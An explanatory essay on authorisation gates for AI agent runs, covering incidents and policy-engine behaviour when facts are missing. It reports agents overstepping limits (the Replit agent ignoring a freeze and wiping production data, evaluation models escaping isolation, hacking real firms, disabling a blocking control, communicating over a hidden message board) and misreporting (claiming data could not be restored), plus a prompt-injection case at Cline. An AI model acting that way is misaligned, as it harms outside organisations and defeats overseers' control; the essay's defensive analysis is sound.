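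A fact counts as evidence if it comes from a source with the authority to establish it, by a route that neither the requester nor the agent can alter. A signed-in session meets this test because the server issued the session identifier after the login. A signed token also meets it, because the login service signs the token's contents with a private key and the gate verifies the signature with the matching public key. If an employee changes the name in the token to a manager's, the signature no longer matches.

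The sentence "I am the release manager and I have approved this" does not meet the test, because anyone can type it. Researchers have studied how readily models accept such claims, but a gate can avoid the problem by never taking identity from the prompt. Oracle's prototype, for example, accepts only verified credentials from the company's identity system and rejects anyone without a recognised role.

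The prompt is still good evidence of what a signed-in caller wants. Using it this way is fairly safe under the intersection rule, because the task can only remove permissions. If an employee writes "Release 4.2, but don't touch the database", the run can lose permission to change the database. Adding "you have my permission to change the database" doesn't give the run that permission if the employee never had it.

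A source can also be reliable on one matter but have no authority on another. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user has let the agent send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user left open. A document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The document has no authority to add a recipient, however accurate it is on other matters. Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" does not solve this, since a single "yes" to "may this leave the company?" is enough to release confidential data.

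Vuppala points out that if an agent can approve its own requests, the record of approval is worthless. For risky requests, he wants a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a hardware key. The record should state what the person saw and cover only that. In his design, the service that grants access reads the details from this record and ignores the agent's description of them.

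### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose code is on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an issue. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how an agent that sorted these issues led to an unauthorised release.

- **21 December 2025:** Cline added a workflow that started Claude Code on each new issue.
- **1 January 2026:** Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported that the workflow was vulnerable.
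- **9 February:** Khan published his findings, the company having failed to act on the report. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages.
- **17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time:** Somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.
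- **17 February, 11:23 a.m.:** By this time Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token, after an exposure of about eight hours.

Before Claude starts, Anthropic's integration checks who triggered the run. On issues, that person must have write access (permission to change the repository), or the run fails. This is a simple session gate. Cline waived the requirement for everybody, presumably because most people who report problems have no write access. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's documentation flagged the waiver as risky, but Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow used it.

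Cline also gave the agent a tool for running shell commands. A stranger could open an issue containing instructions, and the agent could carry them out with privileges the stranger lacked. Rizwan describes how an attacker could then reach the company's publishing credentials. The agent was a confused deputy, because the run carried the workflow's authority no matter who opened the issue. Under the intersection rule, a stranger's run could have read the public code and commented on the issue, but not run commands on Cline's build machine.

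The harm was small by the company's account. The unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Rizwan reports no malicious code and no access to user data, and Cline's audit found no other unauthorised releases. The Hacker News cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads and reports that an outside researcher, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, also rated the impact as low. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that StepSecurity, a security company, detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication.

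Cline removed the issue-sorting workflows and limited any future automation of this kind to read-only access without a shell. It replaced all its publishing credentials, stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and isolated its release process further. It now tests whether an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page, which had failed to list the exposed token. When Rizwan wrote, the company was still setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports.

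If Cline had kept the write-access check from the start, a stranger's issue would not have started the agent, so strangers could not have used the route that Rizwan describes. But the workflow would have lost most of its usefulness, because the agent would have sorted only issues from people who could already change the code.

Restoring the check later might not have helped. Cline went further on 9 February and removed the workflow, but the unauthorised release still came eight days later. A gate can refuse new runs, but it cannot undo the exposure of a credential in an earlier run. It also would not have made the company answer Khan's report sooner or delete the right token.

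The check also depends on good evidence. The Hacker News reported that in some cases the check accepted an account's name as proof of trust, until Anthropic fixed it in 2026. Even a sound check covers only the person who starts the run. If a maintainer with write access asks the agent to look at a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the agent still reads the stranger's text. Removing the agent's shell access, as Cline now intends to do for any future automation, limits the damage in that case too.

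## Whether the environment is the one that was approved

An agent that starts in the wrong environment can do damage even if the employee is authorised to release the billing service and the run has exactly the permissions the release needs. The working copy of the code might contain a colleague's half-finished edit, or a password labelled "test" might open the production database. CNOE's query contains only the caller and the agent, so it would return yes in both cases. A gate has to examine the environment itself to catch either problem.

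### What a gate can measure

A setting, a label or a line in the prompt records what somebody intended the environment to be. The environment may have changed since, or may never have matched the record. A gate should therefore test the environment where it can, and use the record only to set the expected result.

| Fact | What a gate might assume | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Target branch | The code is on the release branch, because it was yesterday | Read the current branch and commit from the version control system |
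| Credentials | The password is for testing, because its name ends in "-test" | Try to log in to production with it, which should fail |
| Change freeze | The agent knows about the freeze, because somebody mentioned it | Read the freeze from the release system, and confirm that production refuses the run's credentials |
| Network isolation | There is no internet access, because the configuration file rules it out | Try to reach an outside server from inside the environment, by every available path |
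| Active safeguards | The usual filters are on, because they are on for customers | Send a harmless test message that the filters should block |

Some of these tests pass when a connection fails, so a fault elsewhere can make them pass wrongly. An open network looks sealed if the outside server is down, and a production password looks like a test password if production is down. Trying the same connection from a machine where it should succeed can reveal such a fault. If the connection fails there too, the test is inconclusive, and the gate has to treat the fact as missing.

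Every test also needs an expected result. Someone has to record, for example, that a run should use a particular branch and test credentials, with no internet access. Without that record, the gate can detect internet access but has no basis for blocking the run.

### A preflight check for coding agents

A lesson from Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, builds a small check of this kind for a group of coding agents. An orchestrator agent takes a ticket describing one piece of work and starts other agents to write and review the code. Before starting any of them, it runs a short program called a preflight check.

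The program takes the name of the branch (a separate line of changes to the code) that the ticket belongs on. It then runs three tests and stops at the first failure:

1. It reads the name of the current branch from git, the version control system, and compares it with the expected name.
2. It reads git's list of uncommitted changes, which must be empty. Programmers call this a clean working tree.
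3. It searches the computer's program directories for `mvn`, the tool that builds this project.

If all three tests pass, the program exits with code 0. If any test fails, it exits with code 1 and prints the reason, for example that the working tree is not clean.

Baeldung argues for the check mainly because it avoids wasted work. An agent that starts on the wrong branch might work for forty minutes before anything fails, and then somebody has to remove its partial change. The preflight check would stop the same run in ten seconds. Baeldung's figures are illustrative, not measured, but the conditions that make such a run fail exist before it starts, so finding them early takes almost no time.

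The tests are shallow enough to pass when the branch has the right name but lacks last night's changes, or when a file called `mvn` exists but doesn't run. Baeldung also points out that the check has no permanent test cases, because it reads the live state of the computer. To see it fail, a developer has to dirty the working tree by hand, though an automated test could presumably do the same in a temporary repository.

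The larger weakness is how the check stops a run. Baeldung adds a paragraph to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it to run the program first and go no further if the exit code isn't 0. The orchestrator is a language model, so even though the program is reliable, stopping the run depends on the model following that instruction. The orchestrator has also already started when the check runs, so the check protects only the agents that start later.

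The same Baeldung lesson has a better way to enforce a rule. It stops agents from publishing code by banning `git push` in Claude Code's permission settings, which apply whatever the model tries to do. A short script could enforce the preflight check in a similar way, by running it and launching the orchestrator only on exit code 0.

For companies with production systems, Baeldung suggests a broader rule. Agents may use non-production resources freely, a person must approve the use of any resource whose name marks it as production, and the run stops if it is unclear under the policy which kind a target is. This works only if the names are accurate, because a database called "staging" would count as non-production even if it held live customer records.

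### A freeze in words and a freeze in credentials

In July 2025, SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. The incident that followed is the main example in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides. On the ninth day of an eleven-day build, despite repeated instructions not to change anything, the agent ran a command that altered the production database and erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but the restoration worked.

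UT Austin lists four missing protections. The freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore. One credential gave access to both the development and production databases. No one saw the exact database change before the agent made it. The agent's own account was the only record of what it had done.

The shared credential is the problem that a check before the run could have caught. If a gate expecting a development-only run had tried the agent's credential on the production database, the login would have succeeded, and the gate could have refused to start the run. This is an inference from a brief account of the incident, and it assumes someone had recorded that the agent should not have production access.

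A company can enforce a freeze by refusing every run while it lasts, which is simple but also stops work that cannot affect customers. Alternatively, it can start the run with a credential that works only on the development database. If the agent then ignores the freeze, as SaaStr's did, the production database refuses the connection. For the billing service, the restricted credential would let employees keep preparing version 4.2 during a freeze without being able to release it.

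Credentials also help when somebody declares a freeze after the pre-run check has passed, because an administrator can still revoke the production credential. Telling the agent about the freeze instead would again depend on the model to comply.

### The evaluations at Irregular

Before developers release a new model, they test how well it can attack computer systems. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a made-up company's machines and retrieve hidden information. To measure what the model can do, developers run these tests without the safeguards that would normally block such work. That leaves isolation from the internet as the main protection for everyone else.

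That isolation failed in tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several large developers. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had stated in the prompt that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew.

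In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real website. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's staff typically check that an invented name is not in use, but they missed this site because it was obscure. The instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, but in a few runs the models targeted the real site instead.

Anthropic initially dated the earliest of these incidents to April 2026, and a letter from the Office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for taking roughly three months to notice. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, earlier incident that its first search had missed, from another exercise by the same partner in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

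Other developers had similar cases:

- **OpenAI:** MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which an evaluation at Irregular had internet access by mistake and a made-up target shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI said it would review how it sets up risky outside evaluations, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.
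- **Meta:** According to the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside organisation. Meta's statement, as reported in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) noted that Meta had not published a full incident report.
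- **Google:** In September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives the same two causes, an open network at Irregular and a made-up company with a real company's name. Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure.

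Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which it traces to a single exercise. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the first three incidents came from three different exercises and that the network was open in each. Perhaps Irregular means only the exercise with the matching name. Outsiders have little evidence to check, and one critic complained to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that no outside reader could disprove anything in Irregular's post.

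### Would a test before the start have caught the fault?

Testing for internet access before the run would probably have exposed the problem in Anthropic's cases, although this is an inference, since nobody ran the test. The prompt ruled out internet access, so an attempt to reach an outside server from the machines in the exercise should have failed, but it would have succeeded. Anthropic wrote in July that carefully validating every path to the internet before the evaluations would have helped to surface the problem sooner. It concluded in a later assessment that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

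The test would have had to run on every machine in the exercise. Anthropic says the open connection was on the machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation. In an exercise about breaking into one machine after another, a test on the agent's first machine could pass even if a later one had an open connection.

Testing the network would also have been far more reliable than waiting for a model to misuse it. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006 it reviewed, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Irregular adds that the incidents tended to come late, after hundreds of turns. But the open connection was there from the start, whether or not a model used it.

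The same test would probably have caught the fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google, because all three describe unintended internet access at the same evaluator. The inference is weakest for Meta, which has published the least. Looking up the made-up company's name before the run would have helped where the name matched a real domain, but it would not have blocked internet access. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the models reached real systems without any such match. Irregular now wants to review names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain at any time.

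A test would have been less useful for establishing what the companies had agreed. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If Irregular's records for an exercise had listed internet access as allowed while Anthropic expected none, a gate run by Irregular could have detected an open network and approved it. Irregular says it now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, so a gate could check the environment against an expected result that both sides had seen.

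### What the companies changed

Irregular's immediate response was to cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). An outside security expert, Matthew Mittelsteadt, told Semafor that keeping tested models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's head of security engineering, who said that the company's partner had changed its testing processes but did not list the changes.

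Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most detailed list of practices. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused its external cyber evaluations and, briefly, its internal ones. It now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the listed practices, several of which apply before a run starts.

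By default, the environment may connect only to the interface that serves the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the environment. The evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator must also have the model look for a way out, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, with close human supervision and no internet access. Anthropic recommends placing a second isolated environment around the first for this escape test. The model's search can find routes that a fixed list of connection tests would miss, but it takes too long to repeat before each of several thousand runs. It would be sensible to run the escape test whenever somebody changes the environment, and the quick connection tests before every run.

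Evaluators must also confirm that the exercise is solvable, for safety as well as good test design. In one of the July incidents, the model could not reach its intended target, so it looked for alternatives online and scanned about 9,000 of them. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A gate could check that the target responds and that the command for giving up works. Baeldung's search for `mvn` is a similar check with much lower stakes.

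Anthropic also now requires evaluators to list the targets and permitted actions in the prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. In the July incidents, the false claim gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A company could avoid this by making such claims only after testing the network.

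Better wording would not replace isolation. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment partly withdraws this view. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

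A gate can also check whether safeguards have been reduced. In her letter, Senator Blunt Rochester asks how Meta decides who may authorise such reductions. Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A workable rule would let a run start without safeguards only if the isolation tests have just passed. This rule would have blocked the runs at Irregular, where the safeguards were off and the network was open. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three July incidents, so either filters or isolation would probably have been enough to prevent them.

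Anthropic's other additions work during the run. They include a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the software executes the tool call.

### When a correct reading is not enough

An environment check compares the actual state with the approved one, so it cannot help when the approved state is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave its agents internet access for one exercise, so a gate would have found the network open, as approved, and let every run start. According to MINT Lab, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

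In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in July 2026, got around the isolation controls. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They got out through a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages for machines without internet access. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory, a commercial product. OpenAI's technical report describes the flaw the agents exploited as previously unknown.

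A test at the start would probably have found nothing wrong, because direct connections to the internet would have failed and the proxy would have supplied packages, both as intended. This is also an inference, but the flaw was unknown, and a gate can only test for routes that somebody has thought of. An escape test of the kind Anthropic now requires might have found the flaw, since OpenAI's agents found it.

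A stricter definition of isolation could have changed the result of the check. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents had no need for access to a caching proxy. Anthropic's later rule permits a connection only to the model's interface, so the proxy would have failed the check even without a known flaw. Under that rule, evaluators must install in advance every package an exercise needs, which would be a nuisance in long software tasks.

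OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counted roughly 1,200 agents and found that some had joined the attack after coming across an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI's report dates their first use of Artifactory for communication to May, two months earlier. The gate might have revealed this channel by storing a harmless marker from one agent's environment and trying to read it from another's.

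In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage, which was a further warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A gate could use such signals by withdrawing an environment's approval while an incident is unresolved. Every new run would then have had to wait until somebody explained the outage. That would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had connected the outage with the agents at the time.

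A check can pass because it measures the wrong thing, as a series of tests in October 2026 illustrates. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and told them repeatedly not to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs identified them as Gemini agents, which Epoch has not verified. The two organisations moved the tests to a local copy of the site and redirected the site's name to the copy. Some agents then connected to the real site by its IP address, which the redirection did not cover. A start-up test would have had to try the IP address to find this gap, because a test that used the name would have reached the copy and passed.

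Trajectory Labs then blocked the addresses the agents had used and set up a proxy to prevent direct connections, but agents got around both measures. In environments with no network, it included a mock control that appeared to block the connection. The agents tried to switch the control off and succeeded in all three complete runs. A check before those runs would have found the control in place, so only a check repeated during the run could have detected the change.

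## What a policy engine does when a fact is missing

Suppose the gate for the billing release tests whether the agent's machine can reach the internet, but the test is inconclusive because the outside server is down. The gate still sends a request to the policy engine, but the request omits the value for network isolation. Whether the run starts depends on how the rule is written, because two rules that produce the same result for every complete request can produce opposite results for this one.

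### Five conditions that look alike

An error message such as "isolation check failed" could refer to any of five conditions:

| Condition | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unfavourable | The test reached an outside server, so the network is open | Close the network |
| Never supplied | The program that builds the request leaves out the isolation field | Fix the program |
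| Malformed | The field contains "n/a" where the rule expects true or false | Fix the program |
| Out of date | The test passed yesterday, before somebody changed the firewall | Run the test again |
| Could not be fetched | The service that stores the test results is down | Try again later |

Only the first is evidence against the run. Retrying can help after an outage, which is why CNOE's draft reports outages separately from denials. It doesn't help when a program leaves out a field, because the program will leave it out again. An outdated value is the hardest to notice, because the engine receives a well-formed "true" like any other. To catch it, the request must include the time of the test, and the rule must limit the test's age.

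### Permit, deny and unknown

If the isolation field can hold only true or false, a program has to record an inconclusive test as one or the other, with no evidence for either. A third value, unknown, avoids this and combines predictably with known facts. If the caller is not allowed to use the agent, the engine can refuse regardless of network isolation. If the caller is allowed, the decision depends on network isolation, so it is unknown too.

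XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, follows this logic. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four possible decisions:

- Permit
- Deny
- Indeterminate (the engine could not decide, for example because of an error)
- NotApplicable (no policy covers the request)

A newer draft from OASIS, for a language called ACAL, keeps the same four.

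The enforcement point can only start the run or refuse it, so it needs a rule for the other two decisions. Under *deny-biased* enforcement, it starts the run only if the policy engine returns an explicit Permit. A session gate should use this rule, since a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken start. The rule also blocks the run when the policy engine has crashed and returns nothing.

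Under *permit-biased* enforcement, the run starts on any decision except Deny. XACML also defines a base version that leaves the behaviour on Indeterminate and NotApplicable undefined. Support for XACML therefore doesn't guarantee that a product refuses undecided requests. The standard's security notes are confusing here because they require an explicit Permit for access, while the permit-biased option does not.

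A Permit can also come with obligations, such as recording the start in an audit log. The enforcement point may then start the run only if it understands and can carry out the obligations.

OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission. This is dangerous because a policy can fail to match a request just because the policy and the request write the same name differently. If the policy that restricts the deployment agent missed a request for this reason, a gate that treated NotApplicable as permission would start the run even though no rule permitted it. OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies whatever the other policies do not cover.

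### Two rules that agree until a field is missing

Rule A permits the run if the caller may use the agent and the network is isolated. Rule B permits the run if the caller may use the agent, and forbids it if the network is not isolated. When Rule B both permits and forbids a run, the prohibition overrides the permission.

| Caller may use the agent | Network isolated | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
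| Yes | Yes | Start | Start |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Absent | Refuse | Start |
| No | Absent | Refuse | Refuse |

A developer who tests both rules on the four complete requests will find no difference. The rules differ when an authorised caller's request has no isolation field. Rule A permits a request only if there is evidence of isolation, so it refuses this one. Rule B permits an authorised caller's request unless there is evidence of an open network, so it permits this one.

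Deny-biased enforcement doesn't help here. Under Rule B, the policy engine returns a genuine Permit, and the enforcement point correctly starts the run.

OASIS warns about rules like this, giving the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If the engine has no record that someone is a credit risk, it may grant access by mistake. The information might be missing because a server is down or because the person used privacy settings to hide it. Similarly, an employee who controls the program that sends the request could get past Rule B by deleting the isolation field, but would have to forge a value to get past Rule A. OASIS kept such negative rules in XACML because they can be very efficient, but recommends avoiding them where possible.

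### The same request in three policy languages

The table shows what happens in XACML, Cedar and Rego when the caller is allowed to use the agent but the isolation field is missing. The outcomes are for an enforcement point that starts the run only on an explicit permit.

| Language and setting | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0, default | NotApplicable, so refuse | Permit, so start |
| XACML 3.0, field marked as required | Indeterminate, so refuse | Indeterminate, so refuse |
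| Cedar | Deny, so refuse | Allow, so start |
| Rego, with a default of false | False, so refuse | True or false depending on the wording, so start or refuse |

### XACML 3.0

In XACML, Rule A is a single permit rule, and Rule B is a permit rule paired with a deny rule. The context handler collects the facts and returns each as a "bag", which can hold several values or none. If a fact is missing, the result depends on the `MustBePresent` setting, which the policy's author can choose wherever the policy refers to that fact.

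The setting is false by default, so the engine gets an empty bag for a missing fact, and an empty bag matches nothing. If the isolation test is in the rule's target, which determines the requests the rule covers, neither "isolated is true" nor "isolated is false" matches. Rule A is therefore NotApplicable. In Rule B, the denying half is NotApplicable and the permitting half returns Permit.

If `MustBePresent` is true, the missing field makes Rule A and the denying half of Rule B Indeterminate. XACML also records what an Indeterminate rule could have returned without the error. A policy that gives denials priority can therefore withhold the Permit, because the denying half of Rule B might have returned Deny. A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses the run under either rule. A permit-biased enforcement point would start the run under either rule, whether `MustBePresent` is true or false.

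OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a June 2007 message to the committee's mailing list, reported that the standard wrongly made every missing attribute produce Indeterminate. The 2017 edition limits this result to references with `MustBePresent` set to true.

If the engine takes a value from an XML document and can't convert it to the expected type, the result is Indeterminate. But if the request declares the field as text and the policy refers to a true-or-false field, XACML treats the fact as missing because the types don't match. A request could therefore contain the text "false", correctly reporting an open network, and Rule B would still return Permit under the default setting.

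If an outage causes a lookup to fail with an error, the result is Indeterminate, even when `MustBePresent` is false. If the context handler hides the error and returns nothing, the engine gets an empty bag, just as it would if nobody had supplied the field. The programmer who writes the context handler therefore needs to preserve the error.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language with only two final decisions, Allow and Deny. The guide to Cedar covers version 4.5 of the language. Each policy either permits or forbids, and on each request it evaluates to true, false or error. Cedar then combines the results in this order:

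1. If any forbid policy is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

Cedar skips policies that produce errors. In version 4.11.0 of the core package, the source code has no other way of handling errors, and according to a comment there, Cedar decides as if the faulty policy did not exist.

Reading an absent field is an error, and Cedar skips the policy that caused it. Under Rule A, that is the only permit policy, so Cedar returns Deny by default. Under Rule B, it is the forbid policy, so Cedar finds that the permit policy is true and returns Allow. The default denial applies only when no permit policy is true.

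Cedar's designers considered denying every request that produced an error. They rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might start refusing everybody after somebody added a faulty 101st, which is a serious concern for a large service. Cedar instead skips any policy that produces an error. Skipping a permit policy may deny somebody access they should have, but skipping a forbid policy may give somebody access that the company meant to prevent.

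Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so a gate can overrule its decision. The cloud-computing blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an Allow when there are errors. A narrower rule would refuse the run only when the failed policy was a forbid policy, because an error in a permit policy cannot cause a run to start by mistake. Under this rule, a faulty forbid policy could still stop every run.

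Errors can also escape testing. One Cloud Please explains that Cedar does not evaluate the second half of an "and" condition if the first half is false. Suppose a forbid policy applies when the target is production and the network is not isolated, but somebody has misspelled the isolation field. Tests on a staging system would not reveal the mistake, because the target is not production and Cedar would never evaluate the misspelled field. The error would first occur on a production release, and Cedar would then skip the policy.

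### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. In Rego, a missing field is *undefined*, and so is any rule whose conditions depend on it. If `allow` depends on `input.isolated == true` and the field is absent, `allow` is undefined. The line `default allow := false` turns this into a definite refusal. Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends including it where access should depend on an explicit grant. Without that line, the enforcement software must treat a missing result as a refusal.

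Rule B can be written as an `allow` rule that applies when the caller may use the agent and no `deny` rule applies. Its behaviour then depends on how `deny` is worded. The four wordings below give the same result when the field is a boolean (true or false). Their results on other requests follow from the rules in Open Policy Agent's undated guide, *Policy Language*.

| Condition for `deny` | Field absent | Field contains the text "false" |
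|---|---|---|
| `input.isolated == false` | Start | Start |
| `input.isolated != true` | Start | Refuse |
| `not input.isolated` | Refuse | Start |
| `not input.isolated == true` | Refuse | Refuse |

The second wording covers any defined value other than true, but it misses an absent field because in Rego a "not equal" comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined. The third wording catches an absent field because the keyword `not` succeeds on an undefined value. It misses the text "false", though, because any defined value other than the actual false satisfies a condition in Rego. Rule A has the same weakness if its author writes only `input.isolated` instead of comparing the field with true.

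Open Policy Agent's built-in functions also return undefined by default when they hit a runtime error. If a rule uses such a function to look up the isolation result, a failed lookup can therefore look the same as an absent field. The `strict-builtin-errors` option makes these errors stop the evaluation instead.

A `deny` rule can even fail because of a field that appears only in its error message. For example, a rule might find that the network is open, then use `sprintf` to build a message containing the employee's name. If the request lacks the name, the rule produces no result and the denial is lost. Open Policy Agent recommends building messages with string interpolation, a newer method that prints `<undefined>` in place of the name and keeps the denial.

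### Correcting Rule B

The simplest remedy is to replace Rule B with Rule A, so that every fact the run depends on is a condition for permission. This isn't always practical, because a central security team may want one prohibition that applies to every agent while other teams write their own permissions. In that case, the security team can forbid the run *unless* the request shows that the network is isolated, so a missing field would trigger the prohibition.

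Another remedy is to make the field required, with `MustBePresent` in XACML or a schema in Cedar. A schema lists the fields a request should contain and their types. Cedar's validator can check policies against the schema before deployment, which catches misspelled fields and mismatched types. Policies that pass do not produce runtime errors if the requests also follow the schema, so the gate has to check requests as well as policies.

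Making the field optional in the schema can make the same mistake harder to detect. Cedar's validator reports any policy that reads an optional field without checking that it exists. A developer might fix the warning by changing the forbid condition to `context has isolated && !context.isolated`. The policy now passes validation, but when the field is absent the condition is false, so Cedar still returns Allow, now without an error that the gate could detect. The safe version forbids the run `unless { context has isolated && context.isolated }`.

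Open Policy Agent can also use schemas to check the types in Rego policies. Of the wordings above, only `not input.isolated == true` handles both an absent field and the text "false".

None of these remedies helps if the program that builds the request fills in missing facts with favourable values. A developer who is tired of refusals might make it send "isolated: true" whenever the test gives no result. The field would be present and have the right type, so even Rule A would allow the run.

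Companies can find most of the other mistakes by testing with incomplete requests. A developer can take a request that the gate permits, delete one required field at a time, and confirm that the gate refuses each version. For Rules A and B, this adds two tests, and the one without the isolation field would reveal the mistake in Rule B.

### Supplying a fact without granting permission

A refusal can leave the employee stuck even when the missing fact is easy to get. XACML therefore lets the engine return a "missing attribute" status with a list of the facts it needs. The enforcement point can fetch them and resubmit the request. The engine must not list a fact that the previous request already supplied, which prevents an endless exchange. OASIS advises listing the missing facts only when their names would not help an attacker.

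*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applies a similar idea to agents whose instructions change during a task. Its framework checks individual tool calls that change something rather than the start of a run, but a session gate could use the same distinction between facts and permission.

The graph contains the user's permissions, evidence from trusted sources, and their consequences. Links show which items depend on which. For each item, the framework records separately whether its value is current and whether the user has authorised it. Suppose a customer authorises an airline ticket for up to $100 and the fare rises from $80 to $120. The framework updates the payment to $120, which is current but not authorised. If the customer is also booking for a second passenger, that passenger's authorisation stays valid because it does not depend on the changed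 fare.

Before each change, the framework returns one of three results:

- *Authorise*, if all the necessary evidence and permissions are present.
- *Block*, if the action breaks a business rule that the user has no power to waive.
- *Minimal repair*, if something is missing that a trusted source or the user could supply.

The framework fetches missing evidence from a trusted source and asks the user for missing permission. It keeps this repair minimal by leaving out any request that another answer would settle. A customer who gives a reason for cancelling a booking has supplied a fact but has not authorised the cancellation. The framework checks the rules again and, if they allow the cancellation, shows the customer the exact action and its consequences and asks for separate confirmation.

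In the billing release, if the isolation test was inconclusive, the gate would repeat it rather than offer the employee a "continue anyway" button. If the new test found an open network, the gate would block the run. If the network was isolated but the employee wasn't authorised to use the agent, the gate could refer the request to an administrator.

Wang and colleagues tested the framework on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Three models attempted each task once, for 492 attempts. With the company's policy only in the prompt, 75 attempts included at least one change that broke the policy or lacked proper authorisation. With the framework, 8 did, compared with 41, 43 and 45 for three existing safeguards.

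Blocking everything would also prevent unsafe changes, so the share of tasks that agents completed without one is more informative:

| Tasks | Model | Policy in the prompt only | Authorisation closure graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline | Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | 85.1% |
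| Retail | GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| Retail | Gemini-3.6-Flash | 78.1% | 82.5% |

Another comparison on the airline tasks isolates the benefit of obtaining missing information. A version that checked each action but had no structured repair completed 64%, 60% and 66% of tasks safely with the three models, in the table's order. Adding repair raised this to 72%, 64% and 70%. The two smaller gains could be chance, because each is only two more tasks out of 50 and each model attempted each task once.

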